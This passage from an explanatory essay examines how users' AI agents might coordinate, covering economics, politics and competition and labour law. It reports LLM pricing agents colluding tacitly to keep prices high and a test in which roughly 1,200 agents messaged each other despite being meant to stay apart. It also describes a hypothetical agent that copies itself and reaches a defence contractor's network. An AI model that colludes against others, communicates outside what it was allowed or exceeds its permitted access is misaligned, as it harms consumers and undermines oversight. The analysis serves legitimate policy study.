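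When agents don't exchange messages, similarity between them seems to matter more, but the effect depends on how they differ. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and the price was still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. When one agent had less information about its competitor's past prices, the markup fell to 7%. It was only 2% to 8% when the other seller used one of the older learning programs, which couldn't interpret the language model's prices as an invitation to cooperate.

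In Fish and colleagues' market, two GPT-4 agents with different instructions also kept prices above the competitive level. The agent with the more competitive instructions earned more than its rival, so a company has a reason not to copy its competitor's prompt.

Copies of one model may also start to communicate without being told to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a test that should have kept them apart. All of them worked for the same company, so the case shows that agents can coordinate without an instruction, but not that they would do so against their users' competitors.

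### Agents for buyers and workers

Fish and colleagues also tested buyers. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. If the agents competed, both should bid about the full value and earn nothing. When the prompt stressed the benefit of paying less, they bid well below the value. For an item worth $10, their combined profit was about $2.30 per auction, at the seller's expense. The combined profit was only about 12 cents when the prompt stressed the benefit of winning more often.

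*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* tests a setting closer to app-based work, in which a platform posts payouts and agents decide when to accept. Couriers, for example, could earn more if they all let a delivery offer rise from $5 to $8 before anyone took it. The agents couldn't communicate, but in small groups they still obtained more than the competitive payout. This advantage disappeared in larger groups.

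None of these experiments lets the agents of tenants, workers or consumers organize through a private channel and bargain as a bloc with a landlord, employer or shop. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, the buyers also had agents, but only the sellers could message each other. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal acted for real people, but they traded one to one in an open channel.

The results from silent markets probably don't apply well to the building with 100 apartments. The price agents met hundreds of times and saw each other's prices after every round, while the tenants sign one lease a year and can't see their neighbours' leases. Adding sellers also lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' market, where three sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged only 3% more. The agents of sixty tenants would therefore be very unlikely to start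 holding out together just by watching one another.

The experiments with messages are more relevant to the tenants, and they suggest that agents would readily agree on a common demand but might not keep to it. This is uncertain because the simulated agents acted without human approval and often under extreme instructions. With an agent like Muse, each tenant could refuse the agreement or later break it.

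The five paving contractors are a much closer match because they bid against the same few rivals year after year, and each tender reveals who undercut whom. If their agents could only watch the results, Keppo and colleagues' findings suggest that five bidders would be about enough to keep the price competitive. But the five sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment began to coordinate once they could send each other one message per round.

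## Who gains and who loses when users' agents coordinate

When buyers' agents coordinate to win a lower price, the buyers gain at someone else's expense unless the deal also creates new value. Whether it does depends largely on how much competition the sellers faced before the agents began to coordinate.

### A monopolist and a market of cleaners

A hypothetical village has 100 households and one internet provider. The household that values a connection most would pay up to about $100 a month, the next $99, and so on down to nothing. At a price P, the number of subscribers Q is therefore 100 − P, which economists usually write as the demand curve P = 100 − Q. Each connection costs the provider $20 a month.

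The provider earns the most by charging $60. At that price, it has 40 subscribers and makes $40 on each, or $1,600 a month. The subscribers value their connections at $80 on average, so together they gain $800, and the total surplus is $2,400.

Suppose the households' agents form a bloc and force the price down to $20. Eighty households subscribe and gain $3,200 in total, while the provider only covers the cost of the connections. The households gain $2,400 more than they did at $60. Of that, $1,600 was previously the provider's profit, and the other $800 is new value from the 40 connections that nobody bought at the higher price.

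But the provider also has to pay for its cables. If they cost $1,000 a month, it loses money at a price of $20, and it would never have laid them if it had foreseen the bloc. At $40, 60 households would subscribe and the provider would earn $1,200, enough to cover the cables. The village therefore does best in the long run if its bloc doesn't push for the lowest price it can get, even though the provider will accept anything above $20 once the cables are laid.

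The villagers also hire cleaners, and their demand for a weekly cleaning is the same. A hundred cleaners each have time for one more job. One would do it for almost nothing, the next wants $1, and so on, which gives the supply curve P = Q. The cleaners compete, so the price settles at $50, with 50 cleanings a week. Households as a group gain $1,250 a week, and so do the cleaners.

If the households' agents agree to pay no more than $33.33, only about 33 cleaners take the work.

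| | Price | Trades | Buyers gain | Sellers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, no bloc | $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Monopolist, bloc | $20 | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
| Competing sellers, no bloc | $50 | 50 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Competing sellers, buyers' cartel | $33.33 | 33.3 | $1,667 | $556 | $2,222 |

The households gain $417 a week and the cleaners lose $694. The difference of about $278 is the value lost because 17 cleanings no longer happen, even though the households would have paid more for them than the cleaners wanted.

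Even the households' gain depends on who gets the remaining cleanings. At $33.33, twice as many households want a cleaning as there are cleaners willing to come. The table assumes the cleanings go to the households that value them most. If the agents drew lots instead, the households would gain only $1,111, less than they gained without the cartel.

A bloc can therefore raise total surplus when the other side already has market power, but it tends to lower it when the other side is competitive. The American Antitrust Institute's *Buyer Power* (2008) makes a similar distinction. Classic monopsony, the power of a single buyer over many sellers, generally harms suppliers, consumers and efficiency, while buyer power that offsets a strong seller reduces the seller's profits but may help or harm consumers.

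The landlord with 100 apartments is an intermediate case between the provider and the cleaners. He competes with other landlords for new tenants, but his current tenants would have to pay to move. All 100 apartments will still be there if the rent falls, so at first the tenants' bloc mainly moves money from the landlord to the tenants. Later he may repair less and developers may build less, which would hurt future tenants.

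### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith named the favourable case *countervailing power* in a 1952 book. In the chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he argues that strong sellers tend to give rise to strong buyers, because anyone who organises against a monopolist can win a share of its profits. His clearest example is labour. Into the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked twelve-hour days, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight, and normally couldn't move elsewhere. The industry later got one of the country's strongest unions. Farm workers had no significant union, Galbraith argues, because most farmers had no market power and so no extra profit to share. California's large farms did have power over their workers, and those workers kept trying to organise.

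If he is right, people used to organise mostly where it did some good, but this was partly because organising took so much time and effort. The cartel against the cleaners gains each household about $4 a week, which is too little to justify an evening of meetings. It would be worthwhile if agents could do the organising with almost no effort from the households.

Many economists doubt that countervailing power helps consumers even against a monopolist. *Countervailing Power* (Alexander, 2020) considers manufacturers that form a buying group against a monopoly supplier. In theory, the group and the supplier could agree to trade as much as a competitive market would, but in practice they rarely do. Both also gain by charging the manufacturers' customers a monopoly price and sharing the profit. In American health care, several studies found that hospitals charge less where a few large insurers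 dominate, yet patients' premiums rose.

Most of this criticism concerns companies that resell what they buy. A household doesn't resell its internet connection, so it has no customers to overcharge. Alexander concedes in a footnote that consumers could benefit if they bargained together, but adds that they almost never do, except through the federal government. That was a fair assumption in 2020, but personal agents could make such bargaining more common. Her worry would still apply further up the chain, since a supermarket that has to give shoppers a discount may make up the money by paying its farmers or staff less.

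Size alone may also not get buyers a lower price from a monopolist. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) compared the prices that large chains and small independent drugstores paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. The chains got no discount on patented drugs, which only one company could sell, and at most a 2% discount on drugs that several manufacturers sold. Hospitals paid substantially less than drugstores because they could tell their doctors to prescribe a rival drug, while a drugstore has to fill the prescription that a customer brings in.

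Bargaining as a bloc with the internet provider thus promises the largest gain, but that gain may be the hardest to win. The comparison with a drugstore chain is imperfect, because a chain never represents all the buyers. But the villagers would also need a credible alternative, such as satellite internet or a few months offline, and some of them would hate either. Where suppliers do compete, a group can make them compete harder by giving its whole order to one of them (Snyder, 2008, *Countervailing Power*), though its members then have to accept the same heat pump.

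Agents could also help their users by sharing information, without bargaining. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describe a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79, depending on the customer. Instacart said the price tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the results being published. Two organisations had to recruit those volunteers, but shoppers' agents could make the same comparison every day.

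Drivers may have more to learn if agents share information. Candelon and colleagues also report an analysis of 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, but the drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation and before costs. Uber's share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures. The company sees both the fare and the driver's pay, while the passenger sees only the fare and the driver sees only the pay, but their agents could combine the two.

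### People with no agent or a weaker one

Lower prices for people with agents can mean higher prices for everyone else. Suppose an internet provider in a competitive market needs an average of $60 a month per customer to survive. If half its customers have agents that phone the retention team and get the price down to $50, the others have to pay $70. If 80% have agents and still pay $50, the remaining 20% have to pay $100. Some of them would probably leave before the price got that high, which would force the provider to offer smaller discounts. But those who stayed would tend to be people who don't notice the price or can't easily switch, such as the very old.

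Agents can also crowd out people who don't have one. Suppose 100 people are looking for an apartment, ten apartments are available, and each person applies for two. Each landlord gets about 20 applications, and each person has about a 10% chance of getting an apartment. If 99 of them get agents that apply for all ten, each landlord gets about 100 applications. The agents' users gain almost nothing, since their chance is still about 10%, but the person without an agent, who still applies for two, now has a chance of about 2%. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether such congestion could erase all the gains from easier searching.

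Some users may have worse agents than others. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. They expect the benefit of extra computing to shrink at some point, which would limit the advantage of the rich. Krier is more optimistic, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiation might go better for whoever spends more on their agent, and a more expensive phone gives a caller no such advantage.

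For the transition, Krier suggests that governments or charities pay for a basic agent, much as they pay for public defenders, or hand out vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools. He would subsidise agents for voting, health care or education, but not for disputes about garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could get the same computing allowance to spend as they like.

A voucher would give a poor tenant a better negotiator but no more money to negotiate with. If the agents on a street bid for quiet, a banker who would pay $500 a month outbids a night nurse who can afford $50, even if the nurse needs the sleep more. Krier sees this problem and proposes that agents decide some questions by equal votes instead. Somebody still has to choose those questions, and the banker and the nurse will probably disagree about which ones should go to a vote.

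### People who have no seat at the table

A negotiation can also go wrong because the people with the most to gain don't yet know they would benefit. Suppose a developer would earn $1 million from a building with 100 apartments, and the neighbours would lose $1.5 million in light, parking and quiet. If the neighbours can block the building, the developer can't afford to buy their consent. But the future tenants would each gain $8,000 beyond the rent they pay, because they would otherwise live further from work. Their combined $800,000 raises the total gain to $1.8 million, which is more than the neighbours would lose, so the building is worthwhile.

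Nobody bargains for these tenants, because they live all over the region and none of them knows that they would have ended up in this building. Agents that make it easier to organise may make the problem worse by mainly helping the neighbours, who already know that they are affected and what they stand to lose.

Krier hopes that agents could let such scattered losers bargain directly with the people blocking the building. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of living in one of the apartments, each should be willing to pay up to $80 to get them built. In principle, their agents could then collect the missing $500,000 by taking $50 from each. But each person would do better to let the others pay, and an agent can hardly tell whether its user's chance is 1% or 0.1%. Children who will need an apartment in twenty years also have no agents to bargain for them.

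### When effort is useful

Agents save people effort, but a reader commenting on Krier's essay argues that certain transaction costs are useful, because overcoming them shows how much people want something or how able they are.

Suppose a town council wants to know whether residents mind losing a bus stop. Going to the hearing takes an evening, which most people value at about $30. If 40 people come, the council can assume that each of them values the stop at $30 or more. If agents write the objections, 2,000 people may send one, including many who would hardly notice the change. The council then knows roughly how many people object, but not how strongly.

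Ability can become harder to judge in the same way. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who produce work to prove their skill. More able people always find this easier, but their advantage can shrink when only the less able use AI. An employer then learns less about applicants' ability from two equally good application letters.

The landlord would face this problem too. Sixty tenants who have spent their evenings in meetings are likely to hold out, but sixty agents may have joined a bloc because their users tapped "yes". The deposits discussed earlier are one way to make joining a sign of commitment again. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to do something similar, such as charging people for each post.

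A fee measures how much people care only if they have similar amounts of money. Effort has the same problem, because spending an evening at a council hearing is much harder for a single mother with two jobs than for a retired teacher. An allowance of, say, ten objections a year for each resident would treat both more equally and still make them choose which objections to file. Much of today's friction probably excludes people without measuring anything useful, but agents will remove the useful friction too.

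### Hidden opinions

Coordination matters in politics as well as in markets. Suppose a town bans criticism of its mayor, and 700 of its 1,000 adults privately oppose the ban. Anyone who objects alone loses their job, so people keep quiet or even praise the mayor. Hearing the praise, everybody concludes that most of the town supports him.

The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why unpopular governments can last for decades and then fall within weeks, as in Eastern Europe in 1989. When a few people speak out, it becomes safer for others to follow. Because people hide their opinions from each other as well as from the police, hardly anyone can predict when this will start.

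With private matching, as in the tenants' escrow, nobody would have to come forward first. If the statements stayed sealed until there were 300 of them, the mayor couldn't easily have everyone fired. Governments have good reason to fear this kind of coordination. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's power to network.

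However, the same agents could make repression easier. People who hide their opinions are safe only as long as nobody knows what they think, and their messages may make this clear to an agent that reads them. A government that can force the agent's provider to hand over its data wouldn't need informers. It could also enter 299 invented opponents and wait for the first real one to join. Dissidents would therefore need strong identity checks and hardware that the government can't get into, and both may be hard to find in a dictatorship.

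A matching service could encourage hidden opinions that don't deserve it. Some people keep quiet about their hatred of a minority because they expect their neighbours to disapprove, and the service would tell them how many of those neighbours share it.

Sealed statements would also help people who plan a coup. Suppose a colonel needs twelve other officers, and each officer he asks has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody does is only 28%. With sealed statements, he wouldn't have to expose himself by asking each of them, though a loyal officer could still enter a false statement to catch the plotters.

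### Whether easier coordination does more good than harm

Forethought warns that coordination technology, especially when it is confidential, could help people fix prices, run crime rings and plot coups, and that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. People may also become more selfish. They now often need a good reputation to find partners, but automated systems might not reward decent behaviour in the same way.

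Even so, Forethought expects that speeding up some versions of the technology would do more good than harm. It argues mainly that the benefits are very large, from higher productivity to fewer wars, and that they include helping everyone else organise against cartels and plotters. It also thinks somebody will build these tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. Some versions, such as software that openly helps a group reach a decision, seem safe to Forethought in almost any case.

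Small cliques with clear interests have always found it fairly easy to organise, as Forethought observes, so easier coordination should help large, scattered groups most. But those groups could include, for example, two hundred contractors who were previously too numerous to fix prices together. The public also can't organise against a plot it doesn't know about. Private channels make plots harder to discover, and a coup may be over before anyone's agent detects it.

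The claim that somebody will build the technology anyway supports working on safer versions, but it doesn't show that the technology is beneficial. Early work could also make harmful versions arrive sooner. Forethought concedes that coordination tools could strengthen bad actors as much as good ones, or more, and that wealthy users may get most of the benefit at first because the computing is expensive.

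It is hard to tell whether the savings from agents' coordination outweigh any added risk of a coup. Suppose coordination saves 100 million households $500 a year each, or $50 billion in total, and a successful coup would do $20 trillion of damage. Both amounts are invented, but if the technology raised the yearly chance of a coup by 0.25 percentage points, the expected damage would cancel the savings. Nobody can estimate the chance of a coup that precisely.

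Forethought says the question is open and calls for more analysis of which versions are safe. Its optimism is easiest to justify for groups that can bargain openly, such as villagers facing a monopoly provider, and much harder to justify for a service that secretly matches strangers for any purpose. However, the people who most need such a service include the mayor's 700 silent opponents.

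## What competition and labour law allow

A court applying competition law to a bloc looks for an agreement, works out who made it, and then considers how harmful agreements of that kind usually are. It doesn't directly weigh whether the bloc does more good than harm. For some groups, above all employees, the court may never consider harm, because other laws protect their right to act together.

### What counts as an agreement

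Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In a 2026 blog post, the antitrust scholar Herb Hovenkamp explains that each of these words requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. Two petrol stations on the same street might watch each other's signs until both charge the monopoly price, without ever communicating. Lawyers call this *tacit collusion*, and it usually doesn't break federal law.

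When two petrol stations keep prices high by matching each other without an agreement, drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* gives two reasons for courts to tolerate this. Equal prices are weak evidence of an agreement, since both stations may be responding to the same rise in the price of oil. A judge also can hardly order a station to ignore its rival's price when setting its own.

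Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1, also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a finished agreement. But it applies only to *undertakings*, meaning people or organisations engaged in an economic activity such as selling goods. In the *FENIN* case (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that buying something is an economic activity only if the buyer will use it for one. A family that buys flour for its own kitchen is therefore not an undertaking, unlike a baker who buys it to make bread for sale.

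Unlike with the two petrol stations, it is usually clear that personal agents in a bloc have made an agreement. The tenants' agents exchange messages, settle on a demand and put down deposits, which is an agreement by any definition. Agents that only read each other's programs are harder to classify. If each program holds out on condition that the other does, the two users have given each other something very close to a promise, even though neither agent has sent a message.

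### Whose agreement it is when software made it

A deal between two programs can bind their users. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. Antitrust law also holds organisations responsible for others who act in their name. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering association liable for the acts of people who appeared to have its authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, but a company that lets one email its competitors would probably find it hard to deny responsibility for what the agent wrote.

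The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *VM Remonts* (2016). An outside adviser worked on the bids of three firms bidding to supply food to schools in a Latvian town, and used one firm's prices to write the other two bids. The court held that a firm is liable for such an adviser if it directed or controlled him, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A company that uses an AI agent to prepare its bids could easily meet one of these conditions.

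Liability can also depend on what the user knew. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies through the system's internal mail that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that an agency had joined the arrangement if it knew of the message and didn't object, but that sending the message wasn't enough to prove that the agency knew of it. It is unclear how a court would apply this to an agent that reads all of its user's mail when the user reads almost none.

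In criminal cases, however, American prosecutors have to prove intent, so a user who didn't know what her agent was agreeing to would be unlikely to go to prison.

All these rules depend on somebody being able to find out whose agent did what. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that this will be easy. In their example, a user lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, the small models that explored the nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues compare the identification the law will need to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

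### Agents that learn to collude on their own

Hovenkamp calls algorithmic software "the perfect cartel manager" because, with the right data, it can easily calculate a cartel's most profitable price. In his account, however, liability depends on what the people involved agreed to. Subscribers who only receive market information are usually not liable, but those who commit to charging the price the software recommends have joined a cartel, even if they never speak to each other.

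A reader asked Hovenkamp about companies that only tell their agents to maximise profit, after which the agents talk to each other and learn that competing on price is less profitable. According to a reply that appears to be his own, the operator has a duty to prevent such collusion if it is foreseeable, but whether courts should treat the collusion itself as price-fixing remains open. This standard is much stricter than the one in the post, since an operator can foresee collusion without agreeing to it. Section 1 doesn't punish carelessness, so a court would have to treat the failure to prevent the collusion as a form of consent.

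In published experiments, simulated sellers' agents have repeatedly formed cartels by email. If foreseeability is the test, a company that gives its pricing agent a profit target and a way to contact competitors can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen collusion. A household whose shopping agent joined a bidding ring would have a much better excuse than that company, though the agent's provider would have a weaker excuse than the household.

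Sethi would also include agents that never exchange a message. He argues that the two reasons for tolerating the petrol stations don't apply to software. A court can test a pricing agent in a simulated market to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. If it does, the court can order the company to replace the agent, without telling the company what to charge.

The simulation would miss agents that overcharge without punishing anyone, as most of Tran and Yu's agents did. Companies could also submit a more competitive prompt for the test than the one they normally use.

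Other lawyers doubt that current law can do this. MLex (2026) reports from a conference in March that Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the law would have to change "a great deal". He sees no obvious way to stop algorithms from using public prices on the web. A columnist in Mint worries instead that the doctrine covering autonomous agents may reach too far.

The dispute is mainly about agents that nobody told to cooperate. If the paving contractors told their agents to find partners for a minimum bid, Hovenkamp and Sethi would both call the arrangement an agreement.

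### Price-fixing as such, or judged by its effects

American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal *per se*, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the price was unreasonable, and the cartel can't defend itself by citing good intentions. The contractors' minimum bid falls into this category. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, under which the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can answer that its benefits outweigh the harm. EU law similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition by their object from those that do so only by their effects.

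Buyers can fix prices too. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the Supreme Court held that Californian sugar refiners had broken the law by agreeing on what to pay beet growers, although the agreement hurt sellers rather than consumers. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it declined to treat a cooperative that bought stock for office-supply shops as automatically illegal. The shops bought as one customer and saved on storage and ordering, whereas the refiners kept buying separately at a price they had agreed on.

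The ring of three users who hold a private auction for a used car is more like the refiners. American prosecutors call such agreements bid rigging, and they have convicted dozens of property investors for agreeing not to bid against each other at foreclosure auctions. The Sherman Act has no exception for people who want the car for themselves. A personal agent told only to "get the car as cheaply as possible" could join such a ring and expose its user to more legal risk than an agent that joins a tenants' bloc.

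### Employees

If the agents of a hundred warehouse employees agree to demand $2 more an hour, they are fixing the price of their users' work, and American law allows it. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour isn't a commodity, and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 prevents federal courts from stopping most strikes. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, even without a union. Their agents could compare payslips and draft a demand, and the employer couldn't lawfully fire anyone for taking part.

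However, the employer only has to bargain with a representative that a majority of the employees supports. Once the employees have such a representative, the employer generally can't bypass it to negotiate pay with them individually. An employee in a unionised warehouse therefore couldn't simply send her agent to ask for a private raise.

In *Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court limited the antitrust exemption to unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. This could matter for AI companies, because a company that supplies the employees' agents isn't a labour group. Supplying software is probably no more a "combination" than supplying telephones would be, but a provider that itself chose the wage demand would be harder to defend.

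The European Court of Justice held in *Albany* (1999) that collective agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions fall outside Article 101.

### Drivers and other independent contractors

Ride-hailing companies usually treat their drivers as independent contractors, whom the National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect. But the antitrust exemption may still cover independent contractors, as the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in a 2022 case about jockeys in Puerto Rico.

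The jockeys received $20 per race, plus a share of the prize money if they finished near the front. In 2016 they refused to ride for three days, demanding a higher fee. The horse owners and the racetrack sued, and a lower court ordered the jockeys to pay more than $1 million. The First Circuit reversed, holding that the exemption depends on whether a dispute is about pay for labour, so the jockeys' status as contractors didn't matter. The Supreme Court had refused to protect a group of fishermen in 1942 because their dispute was about the sale of fish.

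Ride-hailing drivers mostly sell their labour, though they also provide the use of a car, so the jockeys' case should help them. But that ruling binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico. Massachusetts and California have since given drivers a way to unionise and bargain under state supervision, which is meant to protect the resulting agreements from federal antitrust law.

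The European Commission's 2022 guidelines cover people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. Their collective agreements on working conditions fall outside Article 101 if they work through a digital labour platform, work side by side with employees, or earn at least half of their income from one client. The Commission also won't act against solo workers who bargain collectively with a client that has at least ten staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million.

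The protected group clearly includes couriers who work through a delivery app, but usually not plumbers who serve private households. The guidelines don't allow members of this group to agree on the prices consumers pay. And because the guidelines deal with collective bargaining, they might not protect couriers whose agents secretly refuse every delivery offer below €8 without making a demand to the platform.

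### Businesses that buy together

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels. In joint purchasing, the members negotiate and buy through one arrangement. In a buyer cartel, each company deals with the supplier on its own but follows a price the members have agreed on. An arrangement is more likely to count as joint purchasing if the group tells suppliers that it is negotiating for its members and if the members have put the rules of their cooperation in writing.

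Suppose ten cafés want cheaper coffee and use AI agents to negotiate for it. If one agent tells the roaster that it is bargaining for ten cafés, this is probably joint purchasing, and the guidelines don't necessarily require the agent to name them. If the agents privately agree to offer at most €14 a kilo and then write to the roaster separately, the cafés have formed a cartel, even if they pay the same price as they would have through joint purchasing. The agents' private channel may protect the cafés' identities, but it shouldn't hide that they are bargaining together.

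According to the guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to harm competition if the members together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and 15% of the market where they sell. Ten cafés in a large city are far below both thresholds.

American businesses have less official guidance, because in December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In March 2026 the Justice Department was preparing new ones, according to MLex. Daniel Graulich, an adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, told the same conference that a tool is low-risk if its advice is individual and not really based on competitors. He was more concerned about tools that combine information from competing companies.

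A contract that extends every better offer to all members would protect a bloc against side deals, but on a large scale it can also discourage discounts. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* describes similar clauses that prevent merchants from charging less outside a platform. A merchant that has to give the platform every discount may stop offering discounts anywhere. The EU bans such clauses for the largest platforms.

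### Tenants and other consumers

Tenants who rent a home to live in are not undertakings, so Article 101 shouldn't apply to their agreement. Sweden goes further than tolerating such blocs, with a 1978 law under which its tenants' union negotiates rents with landlords.

The same reasoning protects consumers who do more damage, such as the village households whose agents hold down cleaners' pay, because they wouldn't be undertakings either. The provider of their agents would be an undertaking, and the Court of Justice has held consultants liable for helping to run a cartel. But the members of that cartel were themselves undertakings, so the case probably wouldn't help the cleaners.

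In the United States, tenants' position is less settled, because Section 1 has no general exception for consumers. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their loss and collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy. If the bloc of 60 tenants in the expensive building saved $120,000 and a court found the bloc illegal, the landlord could in theory demand $360,000 from any one of them.

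Such a judgment seems unlikely. The tenants barely compete with each other, since each wants to stay in her own apartment. The landlord also knows that they are bargaining as a group, which makes the bloc look more like a purchasing cooperative than like the sugar refiners. Under the rule of reason, he would then have to show that they harmed competition in a real market. In a city with 50,000 rental apartments, 60 tenants are about 0.1% of the renters. A single agent provider that bargained for 40% of the renters could more plausibly harm competition.

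Some states, including New York and California, forbid landlords to retaliate against tenants for joining a tenants' organisation. These laws protect organising more clearly than they protect a joint demand for lower rent. They also generally don't require landlords to negotiate with the organisation, whereas employers have to negotiate with a union. But a 2022 San Francisco ordinance requires many landlords to confer with tenants' associations in good faith.

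### Asking the government for the same thing

A group has much more freedom if it takes its demand to the government. In the *Noerr* case (1961), railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid people to seek such laws together, even if they want to harm their competitors. The protection now also covers groups that lobby officials or go to court together, except for shams such as a baseless lawsuit meant only to burden a rival.

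The tenants' agents could therefore write to the city council together to ask for a limit on rent increases. The five paving contractors' agents could jointly ask the town for a larger road budget, but they wouldn't be allowed to agree on their bids for the work.

The protection doesn't cover a group that uses economic pressure to get more money for itself. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was price-fixing and illegal per se, even though the customer was a government and many people thought the lawyers deserved the money. The lawyers were also independent contractors, so the decision is hard to reconcile with the jockeys' case.

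Boycotts for political goals get more legal protection than boycotts for economic ones. In *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had peacefully boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. Agents that organised a boycott would have to be clear about its goal, because its protection may depend on whether the users want a new law or a lower price.

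### When one provider's model serves every member

In a *hub-and-spoke arrangement*, competitors coordinate through a shared intermediary instead of talking to each other. The classic American case is *Interstate Circuit* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents. The distributors largely did what he asked, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with each other, although there was no proof that they had discussed it.

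The best-known modern hub is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected confidential data from landlords, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies, and used it to advise their competitors. Rules called "guardrails" also overrode the software's normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up.

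The department alleged that the landlords had agreed to share their data, and that by each signing up to use the software as RealPage had designed it, they had also agreed to align how they set rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The settlement restricts how RealPage can use one landlord's data in pricing another's apartments. At runtime, when the software calculates a rent for a particular apartment, it generally can't use competitors' nonpublic data. In training, when RealPage builds the underlying model, it can use such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.

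In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks how these terms will stop RealPage from coordinating prices if it can still recommend rents above the market level. The institute points to the department's own claim that the recommendations raise rents even when landlords don't accept them. In separate lawsuits, renters won nearly $360 million from RealPage and landlords in settlements that a Tennessee court approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

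In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used the same pricing software, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong. The hotels didn't have to follow the software's price recommendations, but they usually did, and an "autopilot" feature could apply them automatically.

Hovenkamp explains the RealPage case by saying the landlords had agreed to charge the recommended rents. The court opinion he quotes describes a less definite agreement, to set rents *based on* their competitors' data. The Justice Department's theory doesn't require a promise to follow each recommendation either. This matters for personal agents because their users may often follow advice but will rarely promise to.

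Suppose 500 wedding photographers each ask the same agent what to charge. If it answers using what the other photographers privately quoted last week, it is doing roughly what the settlement forbids RealPage from doing at runtime. If it uses only published prices, the case against it is much weaker. If all 500 get the same answer because they use the same model, there may be no shared data and no agreement, though their customers could still pay more. Sethi's test for hubs would check whether prices rise with the number of subscribers. A court would have to rule out that the photographers had subscribed because demand was already growing.

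FBT Gibbons advises companies that use agents for pricing or purchasing to treat the RealPage settlement as a template. That is a sensible precaution, but the settlement binds only RealPage, and the court didn't decide whether its conduct was illegal. A shared provider adds little legal risk for the tenants, because they have already openly agreed to act together. It adds more for sellers who never meant to coordinate.

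### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

Four states have passed laws since 2025 that make it easier to act against such software. None of these laws seems aimed at consumers' agents.

| State | In force since | What the law forbids | Does it cover a tenants' agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2025 | Setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords | No |
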